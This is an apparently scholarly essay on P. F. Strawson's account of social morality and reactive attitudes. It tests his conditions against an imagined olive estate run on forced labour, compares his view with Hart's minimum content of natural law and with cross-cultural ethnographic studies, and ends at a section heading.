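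In the second version, custom gives the hands some protection. Owners must feed them through the winter, may not maim them, and must let the old ones keep their huts. The owners believe they owe the hands these things, and when one of them turns an old woman out, the others stop inviting him to dinner. The hands now have a small interest in the actual system. Whether there is enough acknowledgement depends largely on them, since they are most of the people under the rules. If they still work only because of the dogs, the demand is not a moral one. If most of them have come to feel that they owe some work to the people who kept them alive through the winter, the estate meets every condition in the reconstruction.

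Strawson was more careful about such cases. He wrote that when a master recognises moral obligations to his slave, we are "at least one step nearer" to allowing that the slave may recognise a moral obligation in return. He also said that we might be tempted to treat the slave's protected interests as a sort of foothold among those who sanction the rules, but he didn't say that we should. The hands on this estate show why the temptation is worth resisting, since they have claims but only the owners decide whether anyone has violated them.

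The condition of interest also doesn't specify how much protection is enough. Read literally, it would be satisfied if each owner had to give each hand one blanket a year. Strawson partly answered this in what this report calls the universal core, since he doubted that people would acknowledge obligations under a system that secured them neither help nor safety from injury. But that is a prediction about what people will accept, and with enough preaching they might accept such a system anyway.

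In the third version, the owners have gone and the workers run the estate together. Each member owes work at harvest and can call on the others when ill, and any member can accuse another at the monthly meeting. The group's power backs these demands, the members have a stake in the system, and they generally believe that they really do owe each other these things. The same people sanction the rules and live under them, which closes the gap Strawson noticed in the word "sanction".

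Even here the members needn't have the same duties, since the woman who runs the press and the man who keeps the accounts owe the others different things. Nor must they be equals. If the founders' families took a double share of the oil, everyone would still have claims on others and acknowledge some claims on themselves. Hieronymi points out that Strawson assumes only some reciprocity, whereas the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who is similarly concerned with how people regard one another, requires equal standing. The group could therefore meet all of Strawson's conditions while some members still had a serious complaint about how the oil was shared.

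### Does the account excuse oppression?

The second version of the estate is uncomfortable because owners seem able to gain a moral claim to forced labour by giving little in return. An account of morality on which slaves might owe their masters obedience seems to favour the masters.

This worry belongs to a wider complaint about the philosophy that Strawson inspired. Ciurria (2020), in *The Mysterious Case of the Missing Perpetrators*, argues that philosophers have neglected how inequalities of power affect our practices of praise and blame. One example, from the essayist Rebecca Solnit, is a set of American public health guidelines that warned women about the risks of drinking, including violence and unintended pregnancy, without mentioning men. Ciurria argues that if nobody mentions the men, nobody blames them, and a woman who does blame them will struggle to be believed. In *Social Dimensions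 of Moral Responsibility*, the editors Hutchison, Mackenzie and Oshana likewise stress what structural injustice and unequal power imply for theories of responsibility.

In later work quoted by De Mesel and Cuypers, Ciurria directed the complaint at Strawson himself, writing that his theory "conceals the reality of oppression" and legitimises systems of oppression by ignoring them. In the text of a talk published by Biopolitical Philosophy, *Responsibility and the Exclusion of Neurodivergent People, Other-than-human Animals, and Youths* (2024), Ciurria calls Strawson's view a form of "ideal theory", meaning a theory that sets actual injustices aside and so lacks the means to understand them. Ciurria also objects that if a culture's own practices settle who is responsible for what, as many of Strawson's followers hold, we seem unable to say that a whole culture's practices are unjust.

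The first of De Mesel and Cuypers's two replies is that Strawson did not ignore power, since he made it part of the idea of a socially sanctioned demand. This is correct, and the passage about the dominant sub-group, which they don't quote, is even stronger evidence for it. It would also be odd to call the 1961 paper ideal theory when its main test case is slavery. But Ciurria's target was "Freedom and Resentment" and the large literature that grew out of it. Even if Strawson did not ignore power, most of the people who took up his ideas may have.

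The 1961 paper also says little about how power works once people have claims. A hand on the second estate may have a valid claim to winter food but no way to make the owners listen. Ciurria's point about women whom nobody believes applies to her. The condition of interest requires that the system contain demands on the owners for her benefit, but not that she be able to press them.

The second reply is that Strawson was describing moralities, not recommending them. De Mesel and Cuypers say that by a morality he meant a set of demands that people endorse, which may be quite different from the set they should endorse. On this reading, saying that the estate's morality requires the hands to stay no more endorses that requirement than saying that Roman law permitted slavery endorses slavery. They also deny that ignoring oppression amounts to legitimising it. They are right, since a book on an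 unrelated subject, such as bridges, can ignore oppression without legitimising it.

They make their task harder than necessary, however, by leaving out the words "we shall be at least one step nearer to allowing" when they quote Strawson's sentence about the master and the slave. Without those words, Strawson appears to state flatly that a slave with some protection may have a moral obligation to obey. He wrote that we would be closer to saying so.

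The reply answers the charge of legitimising oppression, but I doubt that the account is as purely descriptive as De Mesel and Cuypers make it. Strawson wrote in the first person about what *I* am morally obliged to do when the system protects no interest of mine. An anthropologist's report of what my society thinks I owe would not settle what I do owe. In the example of the estate with the priests, everyone endorses the rule that the hands must stay, so a pure description of what people endorse would include that rule in the estate's morality, whereas the condition of interest excludes it.

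This helps Strawson against the objection that a theory based on practices can never find fault with a whole culture. Biopolitical Philosophy cites the philosopher Victoria McGeer's comparison between being responsible and being fashionable. A coat is fashionable if the people who decide such things agree that it is, so they can't be wrong about it. Moral demands in the 1961 paper are different, since a whole society can sincerely but wrongly believe that its slaves have a moral duty to obey.

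But the test is weak, so the objection from power keeps some of its force. The second estate may pass it. One can accept that result and still help the hands to escape, because on Strawson's account an obligation within an existing morality doesn't settle what anyone should do. But then the account also leaves open whether the hands should go. Hieronymi argues more generally that describing a society's norms gives us no "critical purchase" on them, and she uses ideals such as equality to supply it. Strawson looked for a basis for criticism mainly in the universal core.

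A further problem is that Strawson required acknowledgement to be genuine but not free. He knew that we get our morality largely by training. On the estate, the people who profit from the training also arrange it, and the better they train others, the more easily their system meets the requirement of genuine acknowledgement.

Gaus (2013) offers a stricter test in *On Theorizing about Public Reason*. Gaus, a political philosopher who names Strawson among the few recent writers to have seen social morality clearly, holds that a moral duty truly exists in a society only if (1) an actual social rule imposes it, (2) the rule has the usual features of a moral rule, such as being general and public, and (3) every member can endorse the rule. Members can endorse a rule if it doesn't clash too badly with their own convictions, even if they would have preferred another. Gaus adds that people whose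 training leaves them unable to question their group's rules lack the autonomy that this test is meant to respect.

The rule that the hands may not leave would almost certainly fail Gaus's test, because hardly any of them would find it acceptable if they could stand back from it. They would then have no duty to stay, but, awkwardly, the owners would not thereby have a duty to let them go. "Every member" includes the owners, so a rule that freed the hands would create a duty in the estate's social morality only if the owners could endorse it too and people actually adopted it.

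Strawson's conditions also fail to protect people from whom nobody demands anything, because the condition of interest covers only those on whom the system makes demands. A later version of Ciurria's talk, Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025), criticises Strawson for treating people with serious mental disorders as outside ordinary moral relations, and argues that prejudice and policy put many of them in that position. The talk is about the 1962 essay, but the 1961 definition has a similar gap. Strawson could certainly allow a morality to protect such people, as most moralities protect babies. But if the owners stopped asking anything of the hands who had gone mad, and locked them in a barn, the demands on everyone else could still meet all his conditions.

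## How do resentment and indignation mark the difference?

When someone complains about a neighbour, it may not be obvious whether they are appealing to a rule that the whole street accepts or just want the neighbour to live differently. Strawson's lecture of the following year, on free will and blame, offers some help because it deals with what people feel when others fail to meet their demands.

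Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, imagined someone treading on his hand. The pain may be the same whether the person did it by accident while trying to help him or out of contempt, but the contempt would make him feel a resentment that he wouldn't feel after the accident. Gratitude also depends on the other person's attitude. If your rival's scheme happens to make you rich, you are glad of the money but don't thank the rival. Strawson called resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions.

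Because resentment responds to someone's will, an excuse such as "I was pushed" can remove it by showing that there was no ill will. "He's only a child" instead gives us a reason to stop holding the person to the ordinary demand for regard and to take up what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. Strawson wrote that we can fight such a person but can't quarrel with them.

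Strawson distinguished three classes of reactive attitude. Personal ones, such as resentment, go with demands we make on others for ourselves. Moral ones, such as indignation, go with demands we make on others for other people. Self-reactive ones, such as guilt, go with demands we make on ourselves for others. He wrote that "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes." He thought the three classes occur together in any normal person. Someone who resented every slight and felt guilty about slighting others, but didn't mind when one stranger hurt another, would be a "moral solipsist", and Strawson doubted that anyone could be like that.

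### Who did what to whom

On the usual reading, the three classes of reactive attitude differ only in who is reacting to whom. Hieronymi's formula is that a reactive attitude is p's reaction to the quality of q's will towards r. Suppose Tom steps on Rosa's hand out of spite while Pat looks on. When Rosa resents this, p and r are the same person. When Pat is indignant, p, q and r are all different people. If Tom later feels guilty, p and q are the same person. On this reading, all three people react to the breach of the same demand, from different positions.

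Strawson's text supports this reading well. He wrote that the moral attitudes reflect "exactly the same expectation or demand in a generalized form". But he warned that his description was a little misleading, because "one can feel indignation on one's own account". Indignation must be an attitude one can feel for others, but it need not be felt for others every time. So Rosa can be indignant about her own hand, which the formula does not allow because it counts any reaction she has to her own injury as personal.

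Köglsperger (2026), in *Fitting Blame and the Partiality Problem*, keeps the three positions but says that resentment is only typically the victim's reaction and indignation only typically the bystander's. That is true, but it doesn't explain what makes Rosa's reaction indignation in the atypical case.

### Two kinds of demand

De Mesel and Cuypers explain it by the kind of demand involved. Resentment reflects a personal demand, which someone makes as an individual with interests and ideals of their own. Indignation reflects a socially sanctioned demand, one with a group's approval and power behind it, and the indignant person reacts as a member of a group. They sort the main attitudes like this:

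| | Reaction to another's attitude | Reaction to one's own attitude |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal demand** | resentment | non-moral guilt |
| **Socially sanctioned demand** | indignation | moral guilt |

Rosa's resentment amounts to "Don't do that to me", and her indignation to "We don't do that to others". Indignation can be vicarious because anyone else who belongs to the "we" can share the demand and react in the same way. Rosa can make a personal demand even if nobody else shares it, without appealing to any rule or accepting a similar demand on herself.

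Victims usually react as injured individuals and bystanders as members of a group, so the usual reading gets most cases right. But a mother who sees someone tread on her child's hand may well feel resentment ("Don't treat my child like that") even though she isn't the victim.

The evidence for this reading is mixed. De Mesel and Cuypers argue that Strawson reserved the word "moral" for indignation, blame and punishment, and that he did not use it in the part of the lecture about personal attitudes. The second claim is exaggerated, because in that part he described one kind of person we stop resenting as "morally undeveloped". Still, he did not call resentment itself moral there, and their argument depends on that point.

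The sentence about "exactly the same" demand raises a more serious difficulty. If indignation rests on the same demand as resentment, only made general, the two don't rest on different kinds of demand. De Mesel and Cuypers could say that making a demand general turns it into a different kind of demand, since the group now backs it. But that reply works only for demands that a group could take up, such as the demand not to tread on people's hands, and not for demands that come from one person's ideal.

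Strawson's main example also shows that resentment is not a reliable sign of an ideal. Rosa doesn't need any picture of the good life to mind that her hand was hurt, and a rule against injuring people is a very clear case of social morality. The top row of the table therefore includes ordinary self-interest as well as what Strawson called the region of the ethical.

### Doors, favours and Ashley Wilkes

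De Mesel and Cuypers illustrate the purely personal kind with someone whose ideal is a refined and complicated social life, one of the eight ideals on Strawson's list. This person expects a younger companion to open the restaurant door, although no group the person belongs to requires it. If the companion walks straight in, the person feels resentment but not indignation.

People with refined manners rarely think of them as a private taste, which complicates the example. The older diner may believe that everyone still expects the young to open doors. De Mesel and Cuypers say that an indignant person *perceives* the demand as part of a shared system, so this diner would presumably be indignant, but mistakenly. The indignation would show that the diner takes the demand to be shared, but not whether the group really sanctions it.

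When somebody refuses to help a person in need, both kinds of demand are usually present. The person in need may react both as someone left in trouble and as a member of a society whose members are supposed to help each other, with resentment and indignation mixed. Or the demand may just be "Help me!", with no thought about whether it rests on a rule. De Mesel and Cuypers say that it is then indeterminate which attitude the person has. This seems right, and the usual reading can't allow for it, because it is normally clear whether the person reacting is also the victim.

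Their third case comes from the philosopher Ulrika Carlsson, who wrote about Scarlett O'Hara's love for Ashley Wilkes in *Gone with the Wind*. Ashley doesn't love Scarlett back and has no duty to, but she resents this and he feels guilty. Carlsson accused Strawson of "moral totalitarianism" because she thought he reduced everything between people to moral wrongdoing, which left no room for such feelings. De Mesel and Cuypers reply that Strawson, like Carlsson, allows for them. Scarlett's demand is personal, and no rule gives her a claim to be loved, so she can hold Ashley responsible in some sense without holding him *morally* responsible. His guilt is then also non-moral.

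*Unrequited love, self-victimisation and the target of appropriate resentment* denies that Scarlett's resentment is justified at all. It compares Ashley to Mary, who lets her spare room to the more suitable of two applicants. The other applicant, John, is left with nowhere to live, but Mary has only failed to benefit him, not harmed him. Ashley may feel guilty because he carelessly encouraged Scarlett, in which case she has an ordinary moral complaint, or he may be mistaking regret for guilt.

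This does not refute the classification, since a demand can be both personal and unreasonable. Another problem is that Strawson described resentment as a reaction to injury or indifference, and Ashley is a kind and attentive friend. Strawson's list of personal reactions also includes hurt feelings, which may be a better name for what most disappointed lovers feel, though Scarlett is angry too.

### Persons as such

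Nicholas Sars also rejects the usual reading. As De Mesel and Cuypers report, Sars holds that someone who is indignant about their own injury reacts simply as a person, and in effect asks how one person could treat another like that. Expectations that depend on a particular relationship vary too much from case to case to be moral in this sense, so Sars assigns them to the personal attitudes.

This conflicts with Strawson's claim in 1961 that families, professions and even intimate relationships can have moralities of their own. Sars might be able to explain why doctors are indignant when a colleague gossips about a patient, since betraying a confidence wrongs the patient as a person. The explanation seems harder to extend to an officer who refuses a duel. He hasn't wronged anyone as a person, but his fellow officers are outraged *as officers*. A universal duty to follow the code of one's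 group would cover his case, but Strawson had already found such a rule not quite satisfactory.

The lecture supports Sars more than the paper does. In the lecture, Strawson wrote that the moral attitudes demand goodwill towards everyone on whose behalf we may feel indignation, "i.e. as we now think, towards all men". But the words "as we now think" suggest that this wide scope is a feature of present-day morality, not of morality as such. The phrase also concerns whom the demand protects, and a particular group can demand decent treatment for everybody.

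Sars agrees with De Mesel and Cuypers that Strawson explained moral responsibility by the moral attitudes alone, whereas most commentators have included resentment. *P.F. Strawson on Punishment and the Hypothesis of Symbolic Retribution* (2024) takes the same view of punishment. Strawson thought that a readiness to accept an offender's punishment belongs with our attitudes to the offence, and on this interpretation he meant indignation and disapproval, not resentment. This fits Strawson's 1961 distinction well. A man may bitterly resent an old friend for giving up the simple life they had both admired, but nobody should punish the friend for it.

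### Partial and impartial concern

Chaplin (2023), in *Personal Reactive Attitudes and Partial Responses to Others*, proposes another division, between attitudes that express special concern for particular people, oneself included, and attitudes that express equal concern for anyone. Four examples tell against the usual reading:

- You resent your best friend's partner for having an affair.
- You are grateful to a colleague of your partner's who nominated your partner for an award.
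- You are proud of your brother for learning to control his temper.
- You are ashamed of a friend who got drunk and vandalised a temple.

In each case you react to how someone else behaved or was treated, but with an attitude that the formula limits to your own treatment or conduct. One might reply that you have yourself in mind, since your friend's troubles are partly yours. Chaplin answers that your resentment of the cheating partner should then be only as strong as the small harm to you, when in fact it depends on how badly the partner treated your friend.

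These examples are good evidence against the formula, but they don't show that moral demands are impartial. De Mesel and Cuypers object that some moral demands are partial and some impartial demands are personal. Subjects may make a moral demand of a king that they make of nobody else, and a person whose ideal is selfless service may make a purely personal demand for impartiality. If your best friend ignores you when you are miserable, your complaint is partial, because you wouldn't make it against a stranger. But it may still be moral if you both recognise that you owe each other comfort. Chaplin concedes in a footnote that the 1961 paper fits well with partial demands of this sort, and personally believes that the obligations of close relationships are moral. The disagreement is mostly about what Strawson meant in 1962.

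Chaplin's examples also show how little the fourfold table covers. De Mesel and Cuypers designed it for resentment, indignation and guilt, and it has no obvious place for pride in a brother. Shame about the friend at the temple is a reaction to another person's conduct, but it is very different from resentment or indignation.

### Telling the demands apart

If De Mesel and Cuypers are right, we can tell which kind of demand people are making by asking what they think supports it. Suppose Mara complains that the shopkeeper next door works until midnight. If the noise keeps the street awake, she will expect the other neighbours to take her side, and she will accept that she mustn't run machinery at night either. But if she is upset that anyone would spend their life like that, she is judging the shopkeeper by an ideal, and she may expect no support and have no rule to point to.

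People can get this wrong about themselves. Strawson called the area of these attitudes "a prime realm of self-deception", in a passage that De Mesel and Cuypers quote. People can easily say "We don't do that here" when they mean "I can't stand it". Mara may complain about noise because that sounds more respectable, and she may even believe the complaint.

The method works worst in the smallest groups. Suppose a couple have always phoned each other every night when one of them is away, and then the man stops. The woman could say "Don't do that to me" or "We don't do that", and Strawson's remark about the morality of intimate relationships allows for the second. But the only group that could sanction the demand is the couple, and he is half of it. If he no longer accepts the practice, it is hard to say whether she still speaks for both of them or only for herself.

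## What moral demands do all societies share?

A couple's rule about phoning each other every night binds only the two of them. Some philosophers would say that it is therefore not a moral rule, because moral rules apply to all human beings. Strawson disagreed. He was not persuaded by the formal trick of restating a rule for Samoan witch-doctors as a rule for everybody, on condition that they are Samoan witch-doctors. He pointed out that the same trick would make a ten-year-old's duty to obey at home binding on everybody, on condition that they are ten.

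The more tempting defence is a universal rule that everyone should perform the duties of their station. This at least gives a witch-doctor in Samoa and a dentist in Glasgow the same reason for doing different things. Strawson did not explain why he found this defence unsatisfactory, but one reason follows from his condition of interest. The field hands' station on the imaginary olive estate is to pick olives and never leave, so the rule would make this their moral duty even if the estate did nothing for them.

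Strawson also had two positive reasons for denying that moral demands are simply demands on human beings as such. First, a system of demands that suits one community may be impossible in another. The demands Spartans made on one another, for example, made sense among men who ate in common messes while a subject population grew the food. Second, a demand may concern a relationship that most members of a community never enter, as when subjects demand that their king hear petitions, which they can't demand of one another.

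### The universal core

Strawson expected almost any morality to include some obligation to help one another, some obligation not to injure one another, some form of honesty, and justice. By justice he meant only reciprocity of claims.

Strawson called these features "logically or humanly necessary", which covers two kinds of necessity. Justice is logically necessary because it follows from what he meant by a morality. The village of hypocrites had no morality at all, not even an unjust one, and nobody needs to study human beings to see this.

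Mutual aid and not injuring others depend partly on what people are like. Strawson's argument for them has a conceptual premise and a factual one:

1. A system of demands is a morality only if people generally acknowledge some of its demands as obligations.
2. People would hardly acknowledge obligations under a system that secured them neither help nor safety from violence.
3. So almost any morality includes some obligation to help and some obligation not to injure.

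The second premise is about human beings. It would be false of creatures that could not be hurt and never needed help, and such creatures might have a morality without either obligation.

The case for honesty as a shared demand is weaker. Strawson said that most kinds of group with a morality recognise a claim not to be deceived, and that "perhaps" most of them could scarcely exist otherwise. His caution seems right, because some groups accept deception within limits. Poker players, for example, accept being deceived during play but expect the truth about who owes what at the end.

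All four requirements are very general. Two societies can both have a rule against injuring people but disagree about which injuries it forbids. One may expect a father to beat a disobedient son, while the other may send the father to prison for it.

### Hart's minimum content of natural law

Hart, in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, reached a similar list in the same year. Believers in natural law hold that reason can discover standards that human laws ought to meet. Hart rejected most of this tradition but thought it contained some good sense, which he called the "minimum content of natural law". He assumed only that people generally want to go on living, and asked what rules they need, given five obvious facts about themselves and their world:

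- **Vulnerability.** People can easily hurt and kill each other, so they need rules that restrict violence.
- **Approximate equality.** Even the strongest person has to sleep, so nobody can dominate the others alone for long. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept a system of mutual restraint.
- **Limited altruism.** People aren't angels, who would need no rules against harming others, or devils, whom no rules could restrain.
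- **Limited resources.** Food and shelter are scarce and take work to produce, so people need some form of property, though it need not be private. Once they divide up the work, they also need a way to make binding promises.
- **Limited understanding and strength of will.** Some people will cheat for a quick gain, so the others need sanctions to assure them that they won't lose by obeying.

Hart knew that these facts could have been different. He imagined people with shells like those of giant land crabs, who drew their food from the air and would have little use for rules about violence or property. He called the connection between the facts and the rules a "natural necessity", and *Opening Hart's Concept of Law* (1986) suggests that the content of his rules ultimately depends on this necessity.

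Hart and Strawson both think that every society must restrict violence, and that people who gain nothing from a set of rules have no reason to follow it willingly. Hart's list of shared demands also includes property and sanctions, which Strawson's does not. Strawson includes a duty to help others, whereas Hart asks mainly for restraint. They also differ about how many people the rules must benefit. Hart thought a society needs enough willing members to coerce the rest, and said that neither law nor accepted morality has to protect everybody. Slave-owning societies, for example, have lasted for centuries. Strawson could accept that as history, but on his account slaves have no moral duty to obey rules that do nothing for them.

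### Three meanings of "minimum"

Talk of a moral minimum can refer to at least three things in Strawson's paper.

| | What it is | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal conception | Morality taken only as the rules that a society needs in order to exist | Nothing in particular. Any set of rules will do if it holds the society together. |
| Universal core | Requirements that Strawson expected in almost any morality | Something very general, such as some help for people in danger |
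| Common morality | The demands that people share across one political society | Something specific, such as stopping after a road accident or having only one spouse at a time |

The fact that every society needs some rules doesn't show that there are particular rules every society needs, just as the fact that everybody has a mother doesn't show that one person is everybody's mother. Strawson therefore had to bring in facts about human interests to support his view that nearly every society needs certain very general rules.

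People who confuse the core of moral demands that all societies share with the common morality of their own society may present local customs as the least that anyone could ask. A politician might say that newcomers need only accept the basic rules of decent behaviour, and mean monogamy, punctuality and a standard of dress on the beach. These demands may be reasonable, but they don't follow from the core. The core also doesn't determine which common morality a society should adopt, and Mitchell doubted that people could choose one without relying on some ideal.

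### What ethnographers have recorded

Strawson and Hart relied on what any reader would know about human beings. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used anthropologists' writings on 60 societies to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

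The 60 societies came from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, whose compilers had chosen them to represent the world's main regions. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 that seemed relevant. They then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

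Of 962 observations of approval or disapproval, 961 were favourable to the cooperative behaviour. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

The score is less impressive than it looks, because a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and a society with no recorded view of bravery did not count against the theory. On average, the researchers found 4.4 of the seven values per society. Still, they looked for a society that condemned any of the seven and didn't find one.

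*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies by having a computer count words in 9,653 paragraphs. Each value had two lists of words, one for the virtue and one for the vice. For example, "give-and-take" was a sign of reciprocity, and "cowardly" was a sign of a failure of heroism. The table gives the share of societies in which each method found each value.

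| Value | 60 societies, human readers | Same 60, computer | Other 196, computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (for the computer, also generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The first two columns show that the computer usually overcounted. In the material from the original 60 societies, it found 110 of the 138 paragraphs that human readers had marked for family values, but it also flagged 469 that they had not, so about four in five of its matches were wrong. Word counts also can't distinguish a passage that praises helping one's family from one that condemns it. Alfano and colleagues argue that the words are about equally frequent in the new societies and the old ones, so the errors should be similar, and the real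 figures for the other 196 are probably close to those in the first column. That's plausible, but relying on this inference makes the larger study weaker evidence than one would expect from a sample of 256 societies.

Neither study was designed to test Strawson's core, and they cover only about half of it. The findings on family and group support his claim about mutual aid, and those on reciprocity support something close to his idea of justice, although the reciprocity category also included revenge. Curry and colleagues did not code for honesty, and they say their theory may or may not explain truth-telling.

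The researchers did not code for injury either. The psychologist Paul Bloom objected in a comment published with the paper. He suspected that anyone who punched a stranger would be in trouble anywhere in the world, and that this might be more central to morality than bravery. The researchers replied that harm is not a separate moral category, because people condemn assault, approve of punishment and may be neutral about harm to rivals or enemies. The reply fits Strawson's view fairly well, since he wrote of a *mutual* obligation not to injure, which leaves room for treating enemies differently.

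The human readers found deference to superiors in 58% of the societies and fairness in only 15%. The fairness figure is low partly because they counted only cases where people settled or prevented a dispute by dividing something. But Strawson's core doesn't include deference, and people who hope to build a tolerant society on what all cultures share may not want it included.

The philosopher David Wong commented that morality, besides supporting cooperation, helps individuals order their own motives by giving them ideals of character and of a worthwhile life. Strawson would have assigned most of this second function to the region of the ethical, so his distinction gives him a reason not to expect a survey of cooperative rules to cover much of it.

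### Ranking, detail and protection

Two societies can share all seven values and still disagree about what to do when those values conflict. Curry and colleagues could record only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it, but they had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse. Wong pointed out that people within one tradition can also disagree in this way. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

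The studies also give little detail about what a shared value requires. They found respect for property almost everywhere, but societies differed over who could own land, goods or other people. A rule against helping a slave to escape might therefore count as evidence that a society respects property. Another comment, by Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, describes an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to split the money three to one, while the other preferred an equal split as fairer. Both could say, perhaps sincerely, that they wanted a fair division.

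The largest gap concerns who is protected. The instructions to the human readers defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that raided other groups' cattle could still count as respecting property. Alfano and colleagues quote a report that the Bedouin considered stealing an enemy's cattle an exploit. On Wogeo, an island near New Guinea, when youths robbed another village's gardens, their relatives regarded it as a good joke.

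People also vary in how much they think they owe to outsiders. *Moral Universalism*, a working paper that uses surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries, found large differences between and within countries. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people generally judged a wrong less severely if it had happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority had approved of it.

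A society may also fail to protect some of its own members, and the archive is poor evidence of whether it does. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use it to compare the morals of rich and poor, or of majorities and minorities. An ethnographer who stayed with the owners of the olive estate would have recorded loyalty to family, respect for superiors and a high regard for property.

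### Criticising a morality from inside

Strawson's account has to explain how anyone on that estate could criticise its morality. He answered that a social morality "contains the seeds of moral criticism". People already recognise some obligations of justice and mutual aid, and critics extend these by analogy to new cases.

Suppose the people of a riverside village have always rescued each other from drowning. One day a pedlar falls in. One villager objects that he isn't from the village, and another replies that he'll drown just the same. If the second view prevails, the villagers extend to outsiders an obligation they already had to each other. Later critics may state the idea behind it in general terms and condemn a whole institution as inhumane. Strawson thought that self-conscious criticism usually appeals in this way to general ideas such as justice, integrity and humanity. He saw in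 this the beginnings of obligations between people who don't share a society.

The account also has consequences that historians could check. Strawson expected people to follow the letter of their rules most rigidly in static, isolated societies, and to be most disoriented when such a society suddenly faces radical change. He agreed that criticism tends to make morality less local. But he rejected some moralists' claim that true morality appears only when this process is complete, and thought their zeal had overcome their sense of reality.

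In *Justice and Morality*, another chapter of his book, Hart wrote that such critics assume that a society's arrangements should not rest on demonstrably false beliefs, and that its protections should extend at least to everyone able and willing to keep the rules. The first assumption is useful on the estate because if an owner says that the workers don't feel the cold as he does, somebody can show him that he is wrong.

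But the owner may admit that the hands feel the cold and say that they are not his concern. A critic can use an analogy to invite him to extend his sense of humanity to them, but he can decline without contradicting himself. He can also deny that he violates Strawson's idea of justice when he insists on his claims against the hands while acknowledging none of theirs. Strawson required this justice "of the members of a moral community", and the owner denies that he and the hands belong to one.

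### Is the account relativist?

Strawson's 1962 essay makes this problem worse by identifying making a demand with being prone to attitudes such as resentment. Hieronymi imagines a society in which everyone naturally has only the memory and self-control of a fairly drunk person in ours. Its members would not resent outbursts or forgotten requests, so these would not be disrespectful there. That seems harmless, but suppose that the men of some society have generally grown up unable to respect women, and that hardly anyone reacts to their contempt. By the same reasoning, the contempt would stop being disrespectful just because it was common.

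Hieronymi thinks that Strawson relied largely on consistency to answer this kind of worry. She doubts that consistency is enough and turns instead to ideals, such as equality or avoiding pain. Contempt for women may meet a society's actual standards but fall short of those an ideal of equality would set, so we can call it respectful in one sense and disrespectful in another. She answers the objection that a critic needs the *correct* ideals by saying that relativism is a different problem from fallibility. Critics can be confident in their ideals without being able to prove them, and it is enough that those ideals could be correct.

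This answers the charge that the theory leaves nobody able to criticise a whole society, but it fits awkwardly with Strawson's view that people can feel the force of many conflicting ideals. Someone with an aristocratic ideal of honour can use it to criticise a society for respecting everybody equally. Hieronymi suspects that equality and fairness have a special place, because reactive attitudes are so sensitive to disrespect, but says she isn't yet ready to explain it. Strawson's own method of extending justice and humanity gives the critic fewer grounds for objection, but it starts from obligations that the opponent already accepts.

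In what she calls armchair social science, Hieronymi also explains how an ideal can change what people demand. Reformers who keep reacting with indignation exhaust themselves and annoy everyone else, who may dismiss them as cranks or attack them. If they stay calm, they seem not to mean what they say. Reformers are more likely to succeed as a group, because they support each other and are harder to dismiss. If the old standard reflects a natural limit, such as a poor memory, they will fail. But if it reflects something people can learn to overcome, like contempt for women, the new standard may spread until it becomes the ordinary one.

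The process of reform depends on people caring what others think of them, so it works best for those whom a society treats badly but still listens to. An estate hand's resentment puts pressure on an owner only if he minds it. Hieronymi counts it as a drawback of dismissing a whole group of reformers that doing so means dehumanising them, but this won't deter owners who already think of the hands as livestock. The hands can still say that the estate wrongs them, and on her account they may well be right, but they will probably need allies among the owners, or some power of their own, before saying so makes a difference. She accepts that reform puts further burdens on people who are already disadvantaged, and has no answer to the complaint that this is unjust.

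Some people can't take part in the process at all, such as the hands who had gone mad and whom the owners locked in a barn. They may be unable to make a claim or acknowledge one, so justice as reciprocity does little for them. An ideal of avoiding pain covers them, but other people have to hold it.

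## Can a shared minimum settle the rules a society needs?

If people unlock the barn because they have come to hold an ideal of avoiding pain, that ideal has changed what they demand of each other. Strawson expected ideals and moral demands to affect one another. He wrote that there are many possibilities for "collision, absorption and interplay", but he described them only briefly.

Social morality and individual ideals conflict when obligations stand in the way of a life that someone admires. A woman who longs to enter a convent may have a father with dementia who needs her at home. Strawson stressed this kind of conflict because it differs from a conflict between duty and self-interest or inclination. The woman believes that the life she would have to give up is the best one there is, and she isn't being selfish or lazy in wanting it.

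Morality becomes part of a person's ideal when the life they most admire is one of faithfully doing their duty. A stationmaster might want nothing more from life than to have worked for forty years without neglecting a signal. For him, being moral matters most, and is not just a condition of other things that matter.

An ideal can also strengthen some moral demands and leave others unchanged. Strawson's example is the command to love one another. Someone who lives by it may sit up all night with a sick stranger but be reluctant to testify in court, because they hate to see anyone punished.

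People can reduce these conflicts by joining groups that share their ideals. A man with an ideal of honour can become an officer in a regiment whose code reflects it. But Strawson thought this has limits, because the members of any group within a political society also come under a wider common morality. This common morality matters more when groups overlap and people move freely between them. If the officer marries a teacher, buys a house from a Quaker and sends his children to the local school, he needs rules that hold between him and all of these people.

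The shared minimum, or universal core, is one possible source of the rules a society needs. It requires only reciprocity, some mutual aid, some restraint from injury and some honesty.

### Sex, parenthood and property

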